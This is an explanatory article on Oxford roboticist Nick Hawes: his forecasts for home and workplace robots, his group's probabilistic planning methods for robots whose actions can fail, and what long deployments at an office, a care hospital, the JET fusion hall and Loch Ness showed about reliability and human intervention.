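# Nick Hawes on safety and trust in deployed robots

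## Who is Nick Hawes, and what does he say robots can do?

Nick Hawes is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the University of Oxford, where he directs the Oxford Robotics Institute. He works on long-term autonomy, the ability of robots to run for days, weeks or months in changing surroundings with little human help. These robots choose their own actions, and some will fail because a door that was open yesterday is shut, a battery drains early or a sensor misses a table. The owner of the building or plant then wants to know how often such failures will happen and what the robot will do next. Hawes has also spent much of his career explaining robots to the public. Since 2011 he has given much the same message, that robots will do narrow jobs well but a household robot that can do anything is a long way off.

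Hawes earned a BSc (1999) and a PhD (2004) in artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Birmingham. In the Science Museum's *In Interview*, he said he chose the subject because he didn't really believe it was a real one. His doctorate was on AI for video games, and he began working on robots a few years later, in a project to build a "cognitive robot". His University of Oxford staff profile, *Nick Hawes*, lists a position at MIT's Media Lab Europe in Dublin, followed by his own research group at Birmingham from 2009. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Nick Hawes*, he coordinated STRANDS, a European Union project on long-running mobile robots, from 2013 to 2017. He moved to Oxford in September 2017 and became director of the institute in 2022. He leads its GOALS (Goal-Oriented Autonomous Long-Lived Systems) group, which studies how robots should make decisions when they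 cannot be sure of the outcome.

### What he means by an autonomous robot

In the University of Birmingham's *The reality of robots in everyday life*, an essay about the Longitude Prize, a British innovation prize, Hawes contrasted traditional industrial robots, whose every move a human expert programs in advance, with autonomous robots, which make decisions for themselves as they go. He added that these decisions were still quite simple, mostly about how and where to move.

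Hawes argues for letting robots make decisions because the world is unpredictable. If it were fixed, he told the AI Summit London in June 2024, "we'd write a Python script and be done", but a robot needs AI because it has to respond to changes (Wodecki, 2024, *Robots as a Data Source*).

A project at Loch Ness illustrates the difference. Hawes described it in Oxford Sparks' *How do you create autonomous robots that can investigate under the sea?* (2022). A small underwater vehicle had to visit a set of sensors and bring back their data. Operators normally script a path beforehand or send a new command each time the vehicle surfaces. A scripted path might run back and forth like a lawnmower's, and the vehicle follows it whatever the water or the data are like. Hawes's group instead gave the vehicle a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. The vehicle used the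 policy to choose its next action based on which beacons it could detect, how much data it had on board and what time it was, without anyone sending commands. People still chose the goals and computed the policy, so the robot's autonomy was limited to how it pursued those goals.

Wodecki reports that in 2024 Hawes also described autonomy as the ability to perform a task or take a measurement in the same way every time. This seems to conflict with his other description, because it sounds like a pre-programmed robot, but the two are consistent if "the same" refers to the result. For example, a robot that must photograph the same gauge every morning will need a different route if somebody leaves a trolley in the corridor.

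Autonomy in this sense does not depend on how many kinds of job a robot can do. In *Oxford Robotics Institute director discusses the truth about AI and robotics* (Ali, 2025), Hawes said that his early robots in offices, care homes and hospitals ran for months on end. He called them "truly autonomous", though they could do only a few kinds of job. By his definition, a robot with two arms and human proportions that could in principle do almost any chore is not autonomous at all if a person steers it from another room.

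### The forecast in 2011, 2014 and 2025

In August 2011 Hawes, then a lecturer at Birmingham, brought a robot named Dora to a recording, which is transcribed in the University of Birmingham's *Nick Hawes* (2011). Asked about the robot butlers promised by science fiction, he said the field could not deliver them because sensing, acting, building the machine and building the intelligence were each so hard. He said people would instead get robots that do "one thing and one thing well". He cited sales figures, which he thought were for 2009, of about a million robot vacuum cleaners and some 27,000 robot lawnmowers. He expected one or two million more robots in homes within two years, and he thought cars were gradually turning into robots.

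Dora was an attempt at the other, more general kind of robot, and its limits explain much of his caution. It could explore a building, draw a map and guess a room's type from the objects in it, such as a kitchen from a kettle. It could run for only an hour or two. It had no arms, and Hawes called manipulation, which means reaching for and grasping things, one of the toughest problems in robotics. Its laser scanner sat at about knee height and missed desks and tables until the team added a Kinect, a cheap 3D sensor that Microsoft made for games. Dora recognised cereal boxes well because they are solid and highly patterned. Towels were hard because cloth is irregular and plain, and glass was hard because the Kinect's infrared light passed through it.

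He said he wanted to work on that last limit next. Nobody had designed the AI in robots like Dora to run for long, and a useful assistant would need weeks of memory to learn where a household keeps its keys. His later career follows fairly directly from this aim.

Hawes said it was "very awkward" to give a date, but he predicted that robots would be more and more commonplace in five to ten years, perhaps in workplaces and businesses before homes. He was a little bolder with the Science Museum, which was about to show Dora at its Robotville festival. He said home robots would become "a luxury item" that a buyer would order online and have working in the house by the next day. The buyer's big problem would be teaching the robot the layout of the house and the habits of the people in it.

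Hawes's University of Birmingham essay on the Longitude Prize is undated, but it was probably written in 2014 or 2015. The prize dates from 2014, and he signed the essay as Senior Lecturer, a title he held from 2013 until 2015 according to his booking agency, Champions Speakers. He had discussed robots for people with dementia on one of the panels that helped to shape the prize. In the essay, he suggested that a robot might remind a resident of things, connect them to relatives and carers, or watch for falls. He didn't describe these uses as far off. But he wrote that the science and engineering needed for physical help, such as helping someone to stand up, cooking or cleaning, was "many tens of years away at least", for both the AI and the robot bodies. He thought researchers were not even close to stating a humanoid with human-like intelligence as a well-formed problem. He expected robotics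 to reach people through special-purpose tools such as floor cleaners, pallet carriers, pipeline monitors, driver aids and prostheses.

By September 2025, when Ali published the interview, Hawes was describing the narrow half of his forecast as already happening. Autonomy was "closer to being business as usual", he said, though in a very limited scope. Logistics robots were quite common, and four-legged robots and drones were increasingly patrolling sites to look for changes that a person should inspect. If he were bringing robots into a business now, he would not look at humanoids "unless I really wanted to take some risks", though there "may be some use cases" within five to ten years. He had also softened his 2011 view that generally intelligent machines were out of reach. He now spoke of roboticists using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many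 tasks, to give robots more general capabilities in unstructured places. He still wanted audiences to leave with a realistic picture, and he warned them against crediting robots with abilities, "or even identities", that don't belong in a tool.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Hawes's claim about special-purpose robots has held, but it was his safest, because a million robot vacuum cleaners had already been sold. His timetable for workplaces, five to ten years from 2011, pointed to 2016 to 2021 and was about right or slightly early. In a short statement in the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Nick Hawes*, he wrote that autonomous vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and supermarket stock-taking robots were "only just entering real-world environments at scale". The statement dates from his time as an associate professor there, so it was written no earlier than September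 2017. Both this and the 2025 judgement are his own, so they show that his views are consistent more than they independently check his predictions.

Humanoids have improved faster than Hawes's early remarks would suggest. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said the change came a couple of years ago, when humanoids at the RoboCup robot football competition began falling over less and teams could run them without a person following each one. He credited better hardware and walking controllers that learn in simulation before being transferred to a real robot. The 2026 competition had 55 humanoid teams. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University reports in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain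 Bolt's 9.58.

Yet Biswas gives businesses much the same advice as Hawes. He says that no humanoid works yet, and that the usual argument for the human shape assumes one that does. That argument is that a humanoid could use the same stairs and tools as people, who built homes and workplaces around their own bodies. He adds that a wheeled robot has a stable base, so to move a block it needs to plan little more than positions. A humanoid also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations, or it falls over. In the same AIhub discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol prefers several task-specific robots working together to one body that does everything. So the 2025 advice still stands a year later. The forecast attached to it is for 2030 to 2035, and is worded so mildly that a handful of working installations would fulfil it.

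The home is the hardest test for robots, and NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is designed to do household chores there. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) put it among the year's best inventions in October. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first robots due in American homes at the end of 2026. NEO will not be fully autonomous at first, and human operators will steer it, which raises doubts about privacy. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale and controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

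NEO only partly matches what Hawes said. It is a luxury item, as he told the Science Museum such robots would be, but for now the buyer also gets a remote worker. He thought that the bodies and the AI were both "many tens of years" away, and the bodies have come much sooner. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes tendon-driven hands with touch sensing and force control, and finds that reliable autonomy for everyday chores is still missing. According to Fung, no robot system can reliably handle a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to folding and ironing. Cloth was too difficult for Dora in 2011 and remains a problem. Only about twelve years have passed, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Of the three forecasts, it is still the one most at risk of being proved wrong, because a NEO that did the housework unaided by 2030 would show that it was off by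 decades.

Hawes also seems to have assumed that useful robots would arrive as modest tools and that the humanoid would come last, if at all. Instead, a company is selling the general-purpose humanoid first, and people will supply its intelligence until the software can. Fung asks whether such a robot can notice its own mistake and recover, and how long it can work before someone has to step in. Hawes drew similar questions from Dora's small set of abilities.

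### What the public record is worth

This account rests on few documents, and the most recent of the three main ones, a 2025 interview, is the weakest source. The interviewer, Tabish Ali, works for the agency that sells Hawes's talks, and he doesn't press Hawes on a deployment that failed or on how he arrived at his estimate of five to ten years for humanoids. Hawes's caution about humanoids is not necessarily more credible for appearing in a promotional interview, because sobriety is part of what the agency offers. A client testimonial on the Champions Speakers page thanks him for separating hype from use cases. The agency also says it interviewed him in August 2024 about emerging technologies for business and his work with autonomous robots. If the 2025 text comes from that conversation, his remarks are a year older than they appear, and the earliest date in his estimate for humanoids is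 2029.

Much of the rest has no published transcript. The 2011 and 2022 podcasts have full transcripts, but Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 49* (2023), on robot decision-making and long-term autonomy, has only a summary alongside the audio. So does the University of Oxford's *Fire and Wire Episode 7*, in which he and the university's Vice-Chancellor, Irene Tracey, discuss the prospects for robots in homes. The IET's *The Robots are Coming* introduces a video of his 2016 lecture in York in a few lines. In March 2026 he spoke at the Oxford Literary Festival with the investor Jim Mellon about the technical and commercial possibilities for robots in the coming years, but the University of Oxford's *Oxford Literary Festival* (2026) gives only the abstract. His latest printed views on humanoids therefore date from September 2025, a year before NEO appeared on TIME's list.

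## How can a robot calculate the risk that its plan will fail?

A robot can calculate this risk if it has a model of what each action might lead to and how likely each result is. Hawes (2020), in *Mission Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Robots*, described missions as the sequences of actions a robot carries out to reach its goals, and noted that the same action does not always have the same result. Hawes (2022), in *Better Autonomy Through Uncertainty*, called the results "inherently stochastic", or subject to chance, because perceiving and acting are hard and every model of the world is partly wrong. A robot with a fixed list of steps gets stuck when a door turns out to be shut, while one that makes a new plan whenever something goes wrong can carry on, but nobody can tell its owner beforehand how often it will finish the job. Hawes's group puts probabilities into the plan to calculate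 that number.

### A model of actions that can fail

The group's basic tool is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define an MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, A, δ, AP, L), where:

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the state in which the robot starts;
- A is a finite set of actions;
- δ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
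- AP is a set of basic statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and L lists the ones that are true in each state.

Planners usually add a cost c(s, a), such as the number of seconds an action is expected to take. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any relevant history, such as whether the robot has already found a door locked. Once a policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state, the only remaining uncertainty is in the outcomes of those actions, and the probability of success is a definite number.

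*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019), which Hawes co-wrote, gives a small example of a robot handling a water bottle in a world of two locations. Each state records where the robot is and whether the bottle is at either location, in the robot's grip or broken. The robot picks the bottle up without breaking it with probability 0.8, puts it down safely with probability 0.9, and always succeeds in driving between the locations. The chance of moving the bottle intact is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

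### From a task to a policy

For a real building, engineers draw a map of points that the robot can visit and links between them. Each link has probabilities and an expected time, which can vary with the time of day. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crossing an area at 9am arrives with probability 0.7, ends up somewhere else with probability 0.2 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded, the chance of getting stuck rises to 0.4. Some links pass through doors, so the state also includes whether each door is open, shut or not yet checked.

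The engineers then write the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for tasks that unfold over time. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). In the paper's main test, the robot must visit rooms v1, v6 and v18 and keep away from v0, where it might block a fire exit:

((¬v0) U v1) ∧ ((¬v0) U v6) ∧ ((¬v0) U v18)

The first bracket means "not at v0 until at v1". The method accepts only "co-safe" formulas, those that a robot can satisfy in finite time.

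Software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine whose state tracks how much of the task is done. For three rooms, it needs one state for each of the eight combinations of rooms visited and a ninth, dead-end state for a robot that has entered v0 too early. The software pairs every state s of the MDP with every state q of the automaton that can occur alongside it. In this combined model, the robot completes the task when it reaches a pair in which the automaton has finished.

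To find the best policy, the software gives each finished pair the value 1 and every other pair 0. It then updates the unfinished pairs again and again:

V(s, q) ← max over a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) V(s′, q′)

Here q′ is the automaton's state after the robot arrives in s′. When the values stop changing, V at the start is the highest achievable probability of success, and the actions that achieve it form the policy. This is a form of probabilistic model checking, which computes from a model the probability that a system meets a formal requirement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the usual calculation gives closer and closer approximations, and that newer variants also guarantee their accuracy.

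In their summer-school slides, *Task Scheduling and Execution for Long-Term Autonomy*, Hawes and Parker (2016) distinguish two problems that much the same calculation can solve: checking that the chance of an error is at most 0.1 whatever the controller does, and finding a controller that keeps it there. Robot planning mostly needs the second. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. In the slides' example of a robot on a six-square grid, if the robot must avoid a hazard with probability at least 0.7, its best chance of visiting a goal again and again is only about 0.23.

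Lacerda and colleagues rank three aims for the robot's policy. It must first maximise the probability of finishing the task, then do as much of the task as possible if a shut door prevents it from finishing, and then save time. The order matters because a robot that only tried to save time might make the task impossible as early as it could, so that it could stop sooner.

### What the 2019 experiments found

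The main test used a simulated office with six rooms, in which each door was open with probability 0.9. The best policy completed the task with probability 0.729, the chance that all three doors were open (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The robot had to detour to achieve this, because the direct route carried a 0.2 chance of ending up at v0. A single direct crossing before the last room would have cut the probability of success to about 0.58. The expected time was 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 for a success and 14.58 for a failure. Failures were quicker because a robot that meets shut doors has less left to do.

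The team also planned a delivery task for a real robot at the Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. The site covered more than 2,000 square metres, and the map had 94 points and four doors that somebody had to hold open. The robot had to collect an object, take it to a colleague and return it if nobody took it. The MDP had 10,976 states, or 16,672 after the software combined it with the automaton. Building the model, solving it and loading the policy took less than seven seconds, which is fast enough to plan each job as it comes in. However, the paper does not test the guarantee by comparing the predicted probability of success with how often the deliveries succeeded.

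### Where the probabilities come from

In the simulated office, the 0.9 for each door was an assumption. A working robot can estimate this figure from experience. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* reports that the group's robots record whether they reached the next point and how long it took. Long deployments such as STRANDS therefore also provide data for these estimates.

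Suppose that a mission passes two independent doors and that the robot has found each one open on 18 of 20 visits. The estimate for each door is 0.9, so the estimated probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the site's operator requires 0.8, the plan passes. But with only 20 visits, the 95% confidence interval for each door runs from about 0.68 to 0.99, and with both doors at the lower end the probability of success is only about 0.47. Both doors are unlikely to be that unreliable, so 0.47 is a pessimistic figure, but the estimate of 0.81 doesn't show how uncertain it is. Even with ten times as many visits, and each door open on 180 of 200, the lower end would be about 0.85 per door and 0.72 for the mission, which is still below the required 0.8.

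In this example, learning provides the 0.9 and updates it as new visits come in. Verification uses it to calculate 0.81, which is the correct probability that two independent doors are both open if each is open 90% of the time. If a caretaker starts locking one of them at noon, the prediction is wrong even though the proof is still valid. Hawes and Parker write on their slides that "results are only as good as the model".

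### Planning with an uncertain model

One answer is to include uncertainty about the model in the plan. *Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots*, a 2020 poster by Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, listed uncertain models as a next step. In *Mission Planning with Uncertain Models* (2022), Hawes explained that designers know some parts of a model for certain, while the robot must learn others between or during missions. He described two kinds of model for this.

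An uncertain MDP replaces the single set of probabilities with a range of possible ones, and a cautious planner plans for the worst of them. In the two-door example, it would assume a success probability of 0.47. It would therefore choose a longer route with a known success probability of 0.6, even though the best estimate for the doors is 0.81.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP instead weighs the possible models by how likely they are. The robot starts with a belief about the transition probabilities T and updates it with Bayes' rule after a history h of actions and results:

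P(T | h) ∝ P(h | T) P(T | h₀)

Here h₀ is the empty history, before the robot has seen anything. The planner treats the history as part of the state, so it can take into account that the robot will know more later. Suppose the robot starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 that a door is open as equally likely. If it then finds each door open on 18 of 20 visits, its average belief for each door is 19/22, or about 0.86, and the probability that the mission succeeds is about 0.75. The same records gave 0.81 before, which met the requirement, but the mission no longer meets it once the planner allows for how few records there are. A different starting belief would give a different answer, and somebody has to choose that belief.

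### Avoiding the worst runs

Even with a perfect model, someone has to decide what the robot should aim for. Suppose it can take a corridor, which always takes 12 minutes, or cut through the canteen, which takes 8 minutes with probability 0.9 and 30 minutes with probability 0.1. The canteen is faster on average, at 10.2 minutes. But in the worst 10% of runs, the canteen takes 30 minutes, while the corridor still takes 12.

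This average over a chosen worst share of outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a cost Z with a continuous distribution and a worst share α, it is:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)]

VaR_α(Z), the value at risk, is the cost at which the worst share begins. In this example, the corridor has the lower CVaR when α is below 0.55, and the canteen does when α is above 0.55.

CVaR also equals the highest average cost that an opponent could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. With α = 0.1, the opponent could raise the chance of a crowded canteen from 0.1 to 1, which gives a CVaR of 30 minutes. The group's algorithms use this definition, so they can find a cautious policy by solving a game against the opponent.

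Rigter, Duckworth, Hawes and colleagues noticed in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) that several policies can have the same best CVaR, and that the usual method may pick a needlessly cautious one. Of these policies, their method chooses the one with the lowest average cost. The robot starts cautiously and takes more risks once doing so can no longer make the run one of the worst.

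They tested it on simulated drives across Los Angeles, using data from 263 traffic sensors. The policy with the shortest average time took 120 minutes overall and 316 minutes in the worst 2% of runs. The risk-averse policy took 164 and 211 minutes. For most purposes, saving 105 minutes on one drive in fifty doesn't justify adding 44 minutes to the average journey. A milder setting, which targeted the worst 20% of runs, seems more useful because it cut the time in those runs from 218 minutes to 172 and raised the average only to 133. The team had added rare traffic jams to the data, so the size of these savings partly reflects that choice.

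*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) combined CVaR with an uncertain model. Reinforcement learning means learning from experience which actions bring the most reward. The paper separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and shrinks with experience, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains even in the right model. For example, a taxi driver doesn't know at first how busy the roads are that day, and even after learning this, may still hit a red light. The software solves a game in which the opponent can make unfavourable models more likely, bad luck more likely, or both.

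In one test, a player started with 10 units of money and bet over six rounds at unknown odds that were probably favourable. A planner that maximised the average result ended with about 59 units on average, but with nothing in the worst 3% of games. The risk-averse planner hardly gambled, and ended with almost exactly 10 units both on average and in the worst 3%. Another cautious planner, which used the average of the possible odds, also ended with nothing in the worst 3%. It underestimated the chance of losing repeatedly, because if the odds are bad, they are bad in every round. A robot that must pass the same unreliable door six times faces the same risk of repeated failure.

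Some operators care more about meeting a deadline than about the average or worst cases. *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) presents controllers for them that have a guaranteed probability of finishing a task within a time limit.

### Missing states, wrong specifications and computing cost

An MDP contains only the states that somebody put into it. In the model for the Milton Keynes delivery task, for example, pressing the button on the robot's screen meant that the sender had put the object in the basket. If somebody pressed the button but forgot the object, the robot would deliver nothing, and the calculation could still count this as a success.

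The group's response is to have robots build more of the model themselves. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Goal Oriented Autonomous Long Lived Systems Research* describes agents that update their models from what they observe, and planning methods that tolerate errors in those models. *Long-term monitoring for robots with probabilistic models* (Stephens, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Hawes and Lacerda supervised, goes further with a method for safely mapping a place that contains an unknown hazard, without a starting map. This is an advance on a fixed list of doors, but the designer still has to know that there may be a hazard and give the robot a way to measure it.

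In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the National University of Singapore let the robot add things to its model that nobody listed. A large language model suggests hypotheses, such as that there may be a plate in the fridge or that a certain button turns on the light. The planner treats each one as true, false or unknown, and adds actions to check it, such as opening the fridge and looking. This flexibility is closer to what a household robot needs, but the owner does not get a calculated probability that the plan will succeed, like the 0.729 in the office test.

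The specification can also be wrong. Lacerda and colleagues prefer temporal logic to the usual method of giving the robot numerical rewards, which they consider cumbersome and error-prone to design. A formula is less ambiguous, but it can still fail to express what its author meant. They wanted the robot to always avoid the fire exit, v0, but their formula forbids it only until the robot has visited the last room. After that, a new task without the same condition could send the robot there.

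The group has also recently worked on cases where the formula is right but the robot's measure of success is misleading. In signal temporal logic, which covers continuous quantities such as distance, a plan's "robustness" score depends on the moment when it comes closest to breaking the rules. If a robot has already passed very close to a wall, keeping well away from a person later can't raise the score, so the robot has no reason to do it. Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, score only the part of the route still ahead. In one example, the planned distance from a person rose from 0.13 to 0.79 metres.

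Over 50 simulated runs of each task, the new score raised the success rate from 80% to 96% when the robot had to stay inside a moving region. When it had to reach a goal and avoid a person, the rate rose from 68% to 74%, only three more successful runs. An existing score based on averages did about as well, with 98% and 72%. The robot replans constantly, but each plan assumes that everything around it stands still, so Ilyes and colleagues say there is no guarantee of safety in operation. Such a guarantee would require a model of how people move.

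The computation required limits all of these methods. Each door in the 2019 model can be open, shut or unchecked, so ten doors alone give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Planning for several robots together multiplies the possibilities further. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018) reduce the computation by using the fact that many of the robots' tasks are independent. In the betting game, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes used a search that concentrates on promising actions. It took about 18 seconds per game, compared with more than 8,600 seconds for a fuller calculation, and the results were almost as good. They still call the method's scalability limited and suggest using a neural network to guide the search in larger problems.

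## What have long deployments taught about reliability, oversight and trust?

The planning methods need records of many earlier journeys, and a robot can collect them only if it keeps running, which was itself a hard problem in 2014. In *Weaving the STRANDS of autonomous robotics*, Hawes (2014) wrote that his largest difficulty was always integration. Parts that worked well alone behaved differently together because their inputs were messier and they competed for an overloaded computer. He added that no simulator could capture all the uncertainty of the real world, including what his team called "inquisitive passers-by". So the team left robots running in other people's workplaces for weeks.

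### STRANDS in an office and a care hospital

Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues report in *The STRANDS Project* (2017) that the project's robots operated for 104 days over four deployments and travelled 116 km. The 104-day figure is from the published abstract; the first preprint gave 2,545 hours, or about 106 days. Both are totals, not the length of one robot's continuous run.

The care site was the Haus der Barmherzigkeit in Vienna, a hospital where about 350 people live, many of them with severe dementia. The robot showed the date, the menu and the news on a touchscreen. On patrol, it checked that certain doors were shut and that a fire extinguisher was in place. The 2015 security site was an office building in Tewkesbury, where the robot learned how people usually walked through the rooms. When somebody took an unusual path, it drove up and asked them to confirm their identity with a card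 reader.

The team measured performance in two ways. System lifetime is how long a robot stays available for work before it has a failure it can't recover from or needs expert help. The autonomy percentage is the share of its permitted time that it spends doing its tasks. In the first Vienna trial, in 2014, the robot worked autonomously for about 49 hours, or 38.8% of the working hours available to it. Unreliable scheduling and difficulty navigating the busy corridors caused most of the problems.

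By 2015 the robots had a list of things to try when they got stuck. If the route was blocked, a robot waited and tried again, then reversed the way it had come, then asked for help on its screen and aloud. If something pressed its bumper, a hardware switch cut the motors and a person had to push the robot clear. If it got stuck on carpet, it commanded a higher wheel speed. In the 2015 deployments, 707 of 1,700 recovery attempts succeeded on blocked routes, 177 of 325 after a pressed bumper, and only 16 of 263 on carpet. An attempt counted as a success if the robot didn't fail again within a minute or a metre.

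Most attempts failed, but a robot could keep trying, and each of the 900 successes may have kept a run from ending. People nearby also helped. Researchers interviewed ten staff members in Vienna, and six had come across the robot while it was asking for help. Two helped it themselves and four fetched somebody else. Some said they didn't know what to do or were afraid of breaking it.

Long runs also made the robots better at their jobs. They used their logs to avoid places where they had got stuck before. In Vienna, the robot learned when and where people used its screen, and the number of uses per day rose, though without a control group the team couldn't show that the learning caused this. The Tewkesbury robot recorded 42,850 walking paths in 2015, and the team tested whether it could recognise a path's type from the first fifth of the path. It recognised 24% of the paths with one week of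 training data and 48% with five weeks, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 72% to 63%. Those results are weak for a robot guard that challenges people, because a wrong answer can mean stopping an employee on the way to their desk.

Other faults were beyond the robots altogether. They had no way to deal with a broken computer component or a subtle network problem.

The Vienna trial is also the best evidence on what people thought of living with such a robot. *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 hours of observation with the ten interviews and 70 staff questionnaires. People were curious about the robot and often enjoyed it, but how useful they found it depended on its tasks and on whether it worked. About 63% of those who answered felt safe when they met it in a corridor, but 25 of 45 did not find its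 behaviour predictable. Staff were split almost evenly on sharing their workspace with a robot, with 35 of 66 fairly willing and 31 not, although the abstract describes them as unwilling. Only about 15% of the hospital's employees replied, and they were judging a robot that was idle or broken for much of the working day.

### Thirty-five days at a fusion reactor

In 2024 Hawes's group tried a newer system in a more dangerous place, the hall of the Joint European Torus (JET) in Oxfordshire. JET was one of the world's largest fusion machines until it shut down, and its hall was still hazardous after experiments with radioactive fuel. The system was a Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, running the group's AutoInspect software.

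In the system described in *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024), an operator first steers the robot around the site while its laser scanner builds a 3D map. Operators then mark the places to inspect and set a timetable. After that, the robot finds its own way. If something blocks a link on the map, the robot drops that link and takes the next shortest route. When the battery runs low, the software blocks new missions and sends the robot to its charger.

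At JET, Spot set out at 11:00 and 15:00 every day to take pictures, temperature and humidity readings, and one-minute measurements of gamma radiation. (Wodecki reports that Hawes spoke of alpha radiation, but the robot carried a gamma detector.) The team had tested almost the same set-up in 2023 at B1, a robotics test facility on the same science park. They counted every time a person changed the state of the system. "Serious" interventions changed something during operation or restarted a small part of the system, and "fatal" ones restarted all the software or the hardware.

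| | B1, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Distance walked | 13.6 km | 15 km |
| Time on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Minor interventions | 12 | 10 |
| Serious interventions | 9 | 1 |
| Fatal interventions | 4 | 5 |
| Longest stretch without a serious or fatal one | 14 days | 15 days |

The team reports an average of 140 hours between serious or fatal interventions at JET and 78 hours at B1, although its own counts for B1 give about 90. These are calendar hours, and the robot spent nearly all of them on its charger. Counting only mission time, somebody had to step in about once an hour at B1 and once every three and a quarter hours at JET. That is a clear improvement, but still far more often than "35 days" suggests.

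More encouragingly, all five fatal interventions at JET came from one bug, in a program that sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected to the robot. They often had to reconnect to adjust the timetable around construction and maintenance work. The team suspects that the same bug caused three of the restarts at B1, though nobody identified it there. Another fault at B1 appeared only after long periods, when heat built up and slowed the robot's computer until the robot lost track of its position. Both faults would probably have gone unnoticed in an afternoon's demonstration.

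The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs the site, makes larger claims in *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*. It says the trial demonstrated that a robot can do part of a fusion facility's maintenance, and that autonomous robots can improve safety and cut costs. Robert Skilton, UKAEA's head of research for remote applications, said the project aimed to validate the technology's reliability and "instil trust and confidence" in it.

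The trial supports the first claim, at least for inspection, because the robot went on its rounds for five weeks in a hall with obstacles and decommissioning staff. But neither account gives costs, compares the robot's readings with a human inspector's, or reports whether anyone at JET trusted the robot more afterwards. Six serious or fatal interventions are also too few to establish a precise failure rate. Even if they were independent, the true average time between them could be anywhere from about 64 to 380 hours, and at B1 they tended to come in clusters. The trial can show even less about rare accidents, since 81 missions without one would still be compatible with an accident rate of nearly 4% per mission. Hawes was more modest in the announcement, saying that such projects show the value of autonomous robots and "ground our science in real use cases".

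### When nobody can step in

At JET an operator could reconnect to the robot and restart it. The underwater vehicle at Loch Ness had no link to an operator while it was submerged. Hawes told Oxford Sparks that if the vehicle detected it was badly lost, it surfaced and floated until somebody fetched it.

The first trip failed because a layer where the water temperature changed sharply interfered with the sound signals between the vehicle and the sensors. The team spent a frustrating week waiting for the vehicle to come back. *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, 2022) compares the vehicle's stored policy with a fixed tour of the sensors on a later trip. Each mission lasted 75 minutes and was scored by the value of the data the vehicle brought back. In one real run of each, the policy scored 8,860 and the fixed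 tour 5,256. Over 20 simulated repeats, the averages were 7,939 and 5,527, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than in the field trial.

If a robot fails on a Scottish loch, it can float there fairly safely, but one that stops in a radioactive building may block a corridor, and somebody may have to go in and get it.

### When to hand control to a person

Wodecki reports that Hawes told the AI Summit London in June 2024 that industrial companies were considering autonomy but largely preferred to keep a human in the loop, with operators who work with the robot and can take control when necessary. Hawes said full autonomy would take time because systems first had to get better at handling uncertainty. In Wodecki's report, he described what customers wanted and what the technology could do, but did not say that a person should always stay in control.

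Hawes's group treats deciding when a robot should ask a person for help as another planning problem. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) includes work with Lacerda and Hawes in which a robot should ask for help only where it performs poorly alone. The method penalizes the use of a person's effort and learns when help is worth the penalty.

People also make mistakes, but many earlier systems assumed that they don't. Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*. In their main example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. At every step, the software chooses whether a person or the autopilot flies it. An alert person takes a good photograph with probability 0.9, a tired one with probability 0.3 and the autopilot with probability 0.6. The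 software can't see whether the person is tired, so it works this out from the results.

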